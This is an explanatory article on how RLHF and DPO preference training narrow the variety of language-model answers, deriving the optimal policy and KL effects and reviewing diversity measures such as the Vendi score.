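# Diverse preference learning for capability and alignment in language models

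## How preference training works and what it does to a model's answers

Preference training is a stage in training a language model. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to give more answers like the ones they chose. This turns a system that only continues text into an assistant people like to use. It also makes the assistant's answers more alike.

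Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, illustrate this with a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. They repeatedly requested the story from a model trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, and compared 100 of the results. Both stories printed in the paper feature "Dr. Amelia" and her ailing or elderly father. A third, from their presentation slides, has Dr. Amelia holding the hand of an ailing grandmother. Each story reads well, and a user would notice the sameness only after asking more than once.

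Response diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary across repeated samples. Answers can differ in wording (lexical diversity) or in meaning (semantic diversity). For example, renaming Dr. Amelia would add a little lexical diversity, while giving her an estranged brother instead of a sick parent would add semantic diversity.

### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the drawn tokens' probabilities, so an answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a distribution over all possible answers y, written π(y | x). Asking the same question 100 times means drawing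 100 times from that distribution, and Dr. Amelia keeps appearing because stories that contain her have most of the probability.

Training changes the distribution in steps. After pre-training on internet text, a model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the SFT dataset covered roughly 13,000 prompts.

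Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that imitation is limited because it trains a model token by token towards one specific response and includes no examples of what to avoid. Preference training compares whole answers, good against bad. Lambert describes it as one of three kinds of training that now follow pre-training. The other two are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct.

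### Preference pairs and the reward model

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

Labelers often disagree. Those who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report a 37% disagreement rate in HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and say that much of it is probably random noise. The pairs can't confirm this because they record only which answer won, not whether the labeler was careless, was choosing between two near-synonyms, or held a different political view from the next labeler.

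To turn the pairs into something a model can maximise, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose A scores 1.39 and B scores 0. Then e^1.39 is about 4, e^0 is 1, and the predicted share of people who prefer A is 4/5, or 80%. Scores of 101.39 and 100 give the same 80%, because only the difference counts.

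A reward model is a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that produces a score r for each answer. For each pair, training minimises the loss −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. If all the labelers chose A, training would keep pushing the scores apart indefinitely. If 80% chose A and 20% chose B, the average loss would reach its minimum of 0.50 at a gap of 1.39 between the scores. A gap of 5 would raise it to 1.01, because the loss would be large whenever a labeler chose B. At this stage, a well-fitted reward model's scores therefore still reflect the labelers' disagreement.

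### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then practises against the reward model. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. Ouyang and colleagues ran this on 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels. The quantity to maximise is

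average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over answers drawn from the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the model as SFT left it. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving.

Understanding the penalty requires three definitions, which an example with two possible answers, A and B, can illustrate. In this example, the reference model assigns a probability of 60% to A and 40% to B, while the model in training has reached 90% and 10%.

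| Quantity | Calculation (natural logarithms) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the trained model: how spread out its probabilities are | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.325 |
| Cross-entropy with the reference model: how improbable the trained model's answers are, on average, under the reference model | −(0.9 ln 0.6 + 0.1 ln 0.4) | 0.551 |
| KL divergence: cross-entropy minus entropy | 0.551 − 0.325 | 0.226 |

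Entropy for two answers is highest, at 0.693, when each has a 50% probability, and it is zero when one is certain. The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical.

Because KL is a difference, subtracting it from the reward has two effects. It lowers the value of answers that the reference model would rarely give, and it adds a bonus for entropy, or variety. Both effects carry the same weight β, whereas Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, gives entropy its own weight. The entropy bonus is intentional. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the KL term stops the model "collapsing to a single mode" and keeps it near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) likewise credits the term with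 preserving diversity and preventing mode collapse, in which nearly all the probability ends up on one or a few answers although others are as good or nearly so.

How well the KL term protects diversity depends on its size relative to the reward. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With β = 0.1 and the earlier scores of 1.39 for A and 0 for B, the unchanged reference model gets an average reward of 0.6 × 1.39 = 0.83 and no penalty. The model that answers A 90% of the time and B 10% gets an average reward of 1.25 and a penalty of 0.1 × 0.226, or about 0.02. That penalty is small next to the 0.42 gain in reward, even though the model has lost more than half of its entropy. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term itself, which was meant to prevent it.

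### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF is awkward to run, since it involves training several models and sampling from one of them throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut to the same objective. The model that best satisfies the RLHF objective has a known mathematical form, and reading that form backwards gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. Up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, and so drops out of any comparison, the reward is

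r̂(x, y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

An answer has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model, and a negative one if training has made it less probable. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −ln σ( β ln( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β ln( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ).

The two logarithms measure how much the probability of the chosen answer and that of the rejected answer have changed since training began. Their difference is the margin by which the model now favours the chosen answer more than the reference model did. The function σ turns this margin into a predicted share of people who prefer the chosen answer, and −ln makes the loss large when that share is low. Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points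 out that the KL constraint enters through π_ref rather than through an explicit penalty.

The two-answer case shows the effect of β. Before training, the model equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted share is 50%. After the model has moved from 60/40 to 90/10 with A as the chosen answer, the logarithms are 0.41 and −1.39. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 1.79 = 0.18, and the predicted share is only 54%. If 80% of labelers chose A, the predicted share is still far too low, so training continues to shift probability towards A even though A already has 90% of it.

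Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that the loss also weights each pair by how incorrectly the implicit reward ranks its two answers, so pairs in the wrong order count most. When they tried a naive version without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

### Token temperature

The usual way to get variety back after training is to change how the software draws tokens. Sampling at token temperature t raises every next-token probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probabilities stay the same at t = 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, these become 75% and 25% at t = 2, and about 99% and 1% at t = 0.5.

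The temperature adjustment applies to each token separately, so small errors add up over a whole answer. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of making no sense. At t = 1.4 that chance rises to 3.6%, and the probability of completing a 50-token story without such an error drops from 61% to 16%. Slocum and colleagues tried this temperature on the doctor story. One result, about a Dr. Amari and a sister with lung cancer, is more or less readable. Another again begins with Dr. Amelia, then breaks down into non-words and scraps of programming code. Soft Preference Learning, which flattens the distribution over whole answers, produced one story about a Dr. Alanna and her mother and another about a Dr. Emma Hughes and her sister. Both are mostly fluent, although a character called Brenden appears in the second without explanation.

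### Alignment and capability

Lost variety matters for both capability and alignment, the two things developers hope to get from training. Alignment here means fitting what people want, including people who disagree with each other. That is broader than what the standard procedure measures. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

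Slocum and colleagues describe a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that answers "minimum wage" 99% of the time pleases the largest group but represents the population badly. The argument for representing the population's views does not apply to questions of fact. Rafailov and colleagues note that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it half the time.

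Capability is success at tasks, in one attempt or in many. Concentrating on the most promising approach makes sense for a single attempt, but it can greatly reduce the chance of success over many. Slocum and colleagues describe a hypothetical geometry problem that can only be solved with coordinates, while 60% of the preferred solutions in the training data use classical constructions. A model that has collapsed onto the majority method may fail no matter how many times anyone runs it. If it had even a 1% chance of solving the problem on each independent attempt, it would have a 72% chance of at least one correct solution in 128 attempts. Researchers call the chance of at least one correct solution in k attempts pass@k.

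Preference training can also make a model less capable. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered much of it by mixing ordinary pre-training updates into the reinforcement learning. This loss is separate from the loss of variety, and a remedy for one may not help the other.

### Who is affected

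Less varied answers most obviously hurt people who want ideas or stories. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's early instruction-following models, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Less variety also hurts systems that sample many solutions and keep the best one, because a repeated solution takes as much computation as a new one and adds nothing. The effect on people with minority views is less visible. The 45% in the survey who did not choose the minimum wage would seldom see their own position in the model's answers, and Slocum and colleagues worry that dominant opinions will grow stronger as more people get their information from language models.

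The same loss compounds when developers train new models on text written by existing ones. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that uniform synthetic data can build systematic bias into the next model and contribute to model collapse, the deterioration of models trained on other models' output. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for 10,000 random personas, each with a first name, city of birth and occupation, more than one in ten were named Astrid.

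## Why maximising preference narrows the range of answers

RLHF and DPO both maximise average reward minus a KL penalty of weight β. The distribution of answers that best meets this goal is usually far narrower than the range of opinions among the people whose choices set the rewards, so a model can lose variety even when training works as designed.

### The distribution that training aims for

For a single prompt, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) over answers y drawn from the model. The quantity to maximise is therefore

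average of [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β · average of ln( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ) ).

This would be a KL divergence if the quantities π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) summed to 1 over all answers. They generally don't, but dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a distribution that does:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

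The objective then equals β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero when π = π*, so π* is the best model. DPO starts from the same formula, so the two methods have the same optimum.

In the earlier two-answer example, with a 60/40 reference model, rewards of 1.39 and 0, and β = 0.1, a 90/10 split scores 1.23 on the objective and answering A every time scores 1.34. The penalty for always answering A is only 0.05, which is the KL divergence, ln(1/0.6) or 0.51, multiplied by β. The exact optimum falls just short of certainty, with odds of about 1.6 million to one in favour of A.

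### From a share of raters to a share of answers

In a well-fitted Bradley–Terry reward model, e^r(A) and e^r(B) stand in the same ratio as p, the share of raters who prefer A, and 1 − p, the share who prefer B. Putting these shares into the formula for π* gives the result that Slocum and colleagues prove for two answers: the probability of A is proportional to π_ref(A) · p^(1/β). In terms of odds,

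π*(A) / π*(B) = ( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β).

If the reference model gives A and B equally often and 80% of raters prefer A, the raters' odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1 the exponent, 1/β, is 10, so the model's odds become 4^10, or 1,048,576 to 1. The ideal model therefore gives B about once in a million answers, although one rater in five prefers it. The same calculation for other cases, again with an even reference model, shows how much the model's odds depend on β.

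| Raters who prefer A | A's share of answers at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

With more than two answers, p becomes the share of people whose favourite is a given answer, if a single set of scores can describe everyone's choices. In the income-inequality survey, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and 20% choose education and job training. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives every answer equal probability, a higher minimum wage makes up 99.996% of the model's answers, and education and job training appears about once in 25,000.

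Slocum and colleagues expect the same effect on wording. If raters only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, they argue, the optimal model will use it nearly all the time. This holds at β = 0.01, where a 51/49 split among raters becomes 98/2 in the model's output. At β = 0.1, a 51/49 split becomes only 60/40, and raters must split 60/40 for the model to reach 98/2.

Exaggerating the majority can be useful when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes. Slocum and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, which cancels individual errors. But the exponent applies equally to careless labels and to real differences of opinion, so the formula cannot discard the errors and keep the differences.

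### Habits that survive when rewards are equal

A model can also end up narrow when nobody prefers one answer to another. If answers A and B earn the same reward, e^(r/β) is the same for both and cancels out of the odds, leaving π_ref(A) / π_ref(B). If the reference model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, the optimal model will also split them 90/10, whatever the value of β.

Exact ties are common in RLVR, because every correct solution gets the same score. Suppose a reference model solves a geometry problem by classical methods in 45% of attempts, by coordinates in 5%, and wrongly in the other 50%. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes almost no errors but keeps the nine-to-one ratio of classical to coordinate solutions, at about 90% and 10%. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash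 and colleagues (2025) count equal verifiable rewards, along with a low β, among the common settings in which the objective itself tends to favour a single kind of answer.

A small difference in reward can overturn such a habit, but it is unlikely to produce an even mixture. In the 90/10 case at β = 0.1, B rises from 10% to 90% of the answers as the share of raters who prefer it rises from 50% to 61%. The two answers are equally common when 55.5% of raters prefer B.

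### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Removing the KL penalty is a simple way to test Slocum and colleagues' case against it. Without the penalty, the objective is the average reward alone, and the model maximises it by always giving the highest-scoring answer. If several answers tie for the highest score, any split among them earns the same average reward, so the objective doesn't favour a balanced one. Removing the penalty therefore cannot restore variety by itself.

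The two terms of the penalty, cross-entropy and entropy, work in opposite directions. Keeping only one term at a time separates their effects. β is 0.1 throughout the table below.

| What the model maximises | 80% of raters prefer A; reference model 50/50 | Equal rewards; reference model 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | A every time | Any split is equally good |
| Reward plus β × entropy | About a million to one for A | 50/50 |
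| Reward minus β × cross-entropy | A every time | A every time |
| Reward minus the full KL penalty | About a million to one for A | 90/10 |

Only the entropy term keeps the model giving B, the less preferred answer. At a weight of 0.1, this term makes almost no difference against an 80/20 preference, and at 0.01 it makes even less. The cross-entropy half of the KL penalty also narrows the model's answers, because it favours whatever the reference model already gives most often. But the large odds against B in the 80/20 case arise because the reward outweighs the small entropy bonus.

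The Soft Preference Learning paper attributes the narrowing to the KL penalty as a whole in its abstract, although its theoretical part describes the penalty's entropy term as maximising diversity. Its conclusion more exactly identifies the problem as the coupling of the entropy term with the term that keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Because β controls both terms, a developer who raises it to get more entropy also ties the model more closely to the reference. If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and the reference model gives each equally often, raising β to 1 would make the trained model give A 80% of the time. But if the reference model gives A only 1% of the time and B 99%, the trained model would give A about 4% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1, neither of which is close to 80%.

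The direction of the KL penalty does not by itself narrow a model's range of answers, though it is sometimes used as an argument against the penalty. In Lambert's standard account, forward KL penalises a model for missing anything in the target distribution, which encourages broad coverage. Reverse KL, the direction used in preference training, penalises a model only where it places probability, so the model can settle on one peak of the target and miss the rest. But the target here is π*, as derived above, not the reference model. If π* had two equally high peaks, a model flexible enough to match it would keep both. GX-Chen and colleagues reach the same view and find that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities.

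In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) analyse a simple model made of two bell-shaped distributions, one for an old behaviour and one for a new one. Training with forward KL on examples of only the new behaviour drives the old behaviour's share to zero, because any probability given to behaviour absent from the data raises the loss. Training with reverse KL towards a target that includes both behaviours brings the model to the target's proportions. They also examine a method that gives extra emphasis to high rewards, and find that it can collapse onto the better-rewarded behaviour if the KL term that limits the model's drift is too weak. The model is much simpler than a language model, but the result shows that reverse KL need not discard a peak.

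The KL penalty can keep an answer's probability above zero and still leave the answer too rare for users to notice. In the 80/20 example, B's probability is one in a million. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) defends the penalty with a proof that the KL-regularised optimum gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference model does, but the proof doesn't support the paper's conclusion that collapse is impossible.

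Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the use of average reward. An average multiplies each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, so frequent answers receive larger updates. In their idealised model of training, the logarithm of the odds between answers i and j changes at the rate

p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j,

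where p is an answer's current probability and a, its advantage, is its reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and wrong answers make up the other 50%. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.5 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The more common one gets an update of 0.15 and the other 0.10, so their odds drift apart although they are equally good.

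This drift happens during training, whereas π* is the policy that training is meant to reach. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of every correct answer then approaches zero. A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards those of the reference model, though Sinha and colleagues say that it "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning. In their experiment on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, put most of its probability on one region even with an entropy bonus, which suggests that the drift can outweigh the bonus. Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the answer's frequency.

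### How real training departs from the formula

The formula describes a perfectly trained model, and actual training runs stop well short of that. For DPO to predict an 80% preference for A at β = 0.1, the model's log-odds of A must rise by 13.9. Moving from 60/40 to 90/10 raises them by only 1.8. Learning rate and training length therefore affect how much variety survives, though neither appears in the formula.

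DPO also learns more slowly from a pair as the model gets better at predicting its label. Each pair's weight is 1 minus the predicted share of people who would choose as the labeler did. This weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 once the model predicts the label with 95% confidence. If a pair has many labels and 80% of them favour A, the opposing updates balance when the model predicts that share, because 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8. A pair with a single label has no opposing updates of its own, so only similar pairs with the opposite label, or the end of training, can stop its margin from growing.

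DPO can make even the chosen answer less probable. Its loss depends on the margin between the two answers, so it can fall while both lose probability. If the chosen answer A and the rejected answer B each start at 40% and drop to 10% and 1%, the odds in favour of A rise from even to 10 to 1 and the loss falls, but 89% of the probability now belongs to answers that no labeler compared. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They describe it as benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

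DPO can make a preferred answer less likely, even in about the simplest setting possible. In one experiment, three models of one to eight billion parameters had to state in a single token whether they agreed with a statement. After SFT on the preferred tokens, the researchers trained each model with DPO on one prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The probability of the preferred token fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, while other spellings such as "yes" gained probability. This added lexical diversity but no semantic diversity. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" gained probability.

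This happens because a network represents each token as a vector of numbers, and a DPO update moves the model in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. If "Never" is −2, "No" is −1 and "Yes" is +1 on a single scale, choosing "No" over "Never" gives a difference of +1, which moves the model towards "Yes". The closer the chosen and rejected answers are, the less of their difference points towards the chosen answer. Rafailov and colleagues describe an update as two separate pushes, one raising the chosen answer and the other lowering the rejected one. When a network represents both answers with the same parameters, the push down can outweigh the push up.

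Razin and colleagues then found the same effect in safety training. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the model had written. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers the model represented most differently prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusals less than filtering did. DPO often improves general instruction following, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement may often be harmless there.

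Displacement can widen or narrow the range of answers, depending on where the lost probability goes, which the two-answer formula cannot predict. Not every fine-tuned model is too narrow to begin with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some combinations of model and dataset produce answers more varied than the target, and that SFT can correct both too little and too much variety.

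### A bias towards familiar text

So far the rewards have stood for what raters think of an answer's quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the ratings themselves contain a cause of collapse. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so annotators may favour a conventional answer over an equally good unusual one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and they model it by splitting the reward:

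r(y) = r_true(y) + b · ln π_ref(y) + noise.

r_true is the answer's real usefulness. The probability of the text under a model that has only been pre-trained measures how familiar the text is, and b is the strength of the bias.

To estimate b, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more probable text received the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of b was 0.57 ± 0.07 when Llama 3.1 405B Base measured probability, and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a value of 0.57 means that if A's tokens are on average 1.5 times as probable as B's, about 56% of raters will prefer A. At β = 0.1, this slight bias multiplies the model's odds in favour of A by ten.

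Putting the split reward into the formula for π* gives a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + b/β) · e^(r_true(y)/β).

Without the bias, a model that splits 90/10 between two equally good answers keeps that split. With b = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 2.5 million to one. That figure applies to answers one token long, because Zhang and colleagues estimated b from log-probability per token, whereas the exponent applies to the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the same bias is 0.0057 per unit of whole-answer log-probability, and the exponent falls to about 1.06.

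Raters favoured more probable text among equally correct answers, but not necessarily because it was familiar. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may well also be more probable. Matching answers on correctness is also a weak control for stories and jokes, whose quality depends mostly on other things.

If the bias is real, a better reward model will reproduce it more accurately, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that collecting more preference data does not remove it. A larger β would weaken the bias's effect on the trained model but would not correct the ratings. Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt rather than the training.

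The causes should affect the odds of similarly good answers in different ways. A habit inherited from the reference model leaves those odds roughly unchanged, while typicality bias makes the reference model's favourite answer even more dominant. If an answer that the reference model seldom gave now dominates, the more likely explanations are a majority preference among the raters or likelihood displacement.

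## Deciding which variety is wanted and measuring it

A narrow range of answers is a problem only when the answers should differ. Someone who asks for several stories doesn't want the same character in all of them, but a model should give the same boiling point for water every time. A developer therefore has to decide what should vary in each kind of task before measuring variety.

### Sorting tasks by what should vary

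*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight categories and states which differences between answers would matter to a user in each, calling these differences functional diversity. The table below groups the categories by what should vary and gives the paper's example prompts.

| What should vary | Kind of task | Example |
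|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | Question with one correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? |
| The choice among correct answers | Question with many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. |
| | Random choice | Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice. |
| The method | Problem with one checkable result | How many divisors does 196 have? |
| | Open-ended design problem | Design a room for comfort and minimal energy consumption. |
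| The content | Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. |
| The viewpoint or emphasis | Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's day gift? |
| | Encyclopedic question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? |

One way to solve the divisor problem is to factor 196 into 2² × 7² and multiply (2 + 1) by (2 + 1). Another is to list the pairs of whole numbers whose product is 196. Both methods should give 9, whereas in the design problem the result can vary along with the method.

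It can be hard to tell whether a prompt calls for one answer or several. The question about the largest Spanish-speaking country is supposed to have one answer, but Mexico has the most people and Argentina the most land. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of answer variety, raises a deeper difficulty with the question "What's the best car to get in 2023?" One person would probably name the same car each time, while a crowd would name many. The developer has to choose whether the model should behave like the person or the crowd.

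Jain and colleagues also tested requests for variety that ignore the task. They drew five answers to each of 344 prompts from five models. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general instructions to be diverse produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. When the instruction specified what should vary, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to a single answer. On mathematics problems, the specific instructions produced two or three solution strategies, but the general ones did not.

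The method depends on the model first identifying the right category. Commercial models did so about 85% of the time and the smaller open models about 50%. The judges also scored the answers by the same definitions as the instructions, which favours the specific instructions.

### Drawing the answers and comparing methods

A reasonable procedure is to draw 16 answers to each prompt. Slocum and colleagues did this for 500 prompts kept out of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew the same number in each of 15 tasks. Diversity should be calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged, because pooling answers across prompts would count differences between the prompts as variety.

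The sampling settings must be the same for every model. Karouzos and colleagues used a token temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues drew ten answers at a temperature of 1, so the two studies' scores are not comparable. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, Karouzos and colleagues scored only the final answer. A developer who wants varied methods would need to score the reasoning too.

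Quality and diversity should be measured on the same answers. Slocum and colleagues did this with one of their quality measures, the average score that a separately trained reward model gave the 16 answers. They also used Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 mostly technical queries, which measures general ability but not the quality of the varied answers to the original prompts.

Comparing methods at one setting each isn't enough, because changing a method's settings can often increase diversity while lowering quality. Suppose method A scores 70 for quality and 0.20 for diversity, while method B scores 64 and 0.30. Raising A's temperature until its diversity also reaches 0.30 makes the comparison fair. If A's quality falls to 58, B is better at that level of diversity. Repeating this at many settings gives a curve for each method. Slocum and colleagues produced the DPO curve by sampling at token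 temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and the Soft Preference Learning curve by training at eight global temperatures from 1 to 11.

The choice of measures changes the shape of these curves. When Jain and colleagues measured GPT-4o's diversity by vocabulary and its quality by a reward model, more variety came with a large loss of quality. The loss became negligible when language models judged diversity according to the task and graded quality against a checklist written for each prompt. But Jain and colleagues changed both measures at once, and the checklist scores run only from 1 to 5, so a small decline among good answers would be hard to detect.

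### Measures of diversity

**Distinct n-grams** measure lexical diversity. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. Together, "the doctor smiled" and "the doctor wept" contain four two-word runs, three of them distinct, so they score 0.75.

**Mean embedding distance** measures semantic diversity. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and answers with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The distance between two answers is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and the metric averages this distance over pairs of answers. Slocum and colleagues' formula includes each answer's distance from itself, which is always zero, so 16 answers at right angles to each other would score 0.94 instead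 of 1.

**Disagreement** measures whether answers make conflicting claims. Karouzos and colleagues used an inference model, which judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On their scale, a score above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications. Slocum and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to rate the logical agreement of two answers from 1 to 5, then subtracted the rating from 5. In other prompts, they gave it four answers and asked how much the content, perspective or surface form varied. A high disagreement score can mean that a model offers several viewpoints or that it is incoherent, and Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which applies to their results on contested topics.

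**The Vendi score** estimates how many different answers a sample effectively contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define it from the similarities between all pairs of answers. For n answers, these similarities form an n × n matrix with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing the matrix by n gives eigenvalues λ that sum to 1. Each one is the share of the sample that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

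Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ ln λ ).

Take four answers that form two identical pairs, A, A, B and B, where A and B have nothing in common. The similarity matrix is

| | A | A | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by 4 turns every 1 into 0.25. Each pair then forms a 2 × 2 block of 0.25s with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, so the whole matrix has eigenvalues 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The zeros add nothing to the entropy, which is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.693. Since exp(0.693) = 2, the four answers count as two.

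The next table compares the Vendi score with simpler measures for other sets of four answers. The mean distance here leaves out each answer's distance from itself.

| Four answers | Different answers | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, A, A, B | 2 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| A, A, B, B | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| A, A, B, C | 3 | 0.83 | 2.83 |
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 1 | 4 |

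Counting distinct items gives A, A, A, B the same score as A, A, B, B, although the first set is more repetitive. The Vendi score also allows for partial similarity. If A and B had a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0, the second set would score 1.75 instead of 2. The result therefore depends on the similarity function, which Friedman and Dieng leave to the user.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to a family of scores that weight common and rare answers differently. For the answers A, A, A, B, the score of order 0.1 is 1.97, close to the count of two distinct answers, while the score of infinite order is 1.33 because it depends only on the largest group. The paper recommends orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

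### Agreement with human judgement

To compare several measures with people's judgements, Jain and colleagues asked 22 annotators to label 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or different. Half received a general instruction to look for differences a user would find meaningful, and the other half received the definition for the task's category. The two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90, which suggests that the categories match distinctions people already make.

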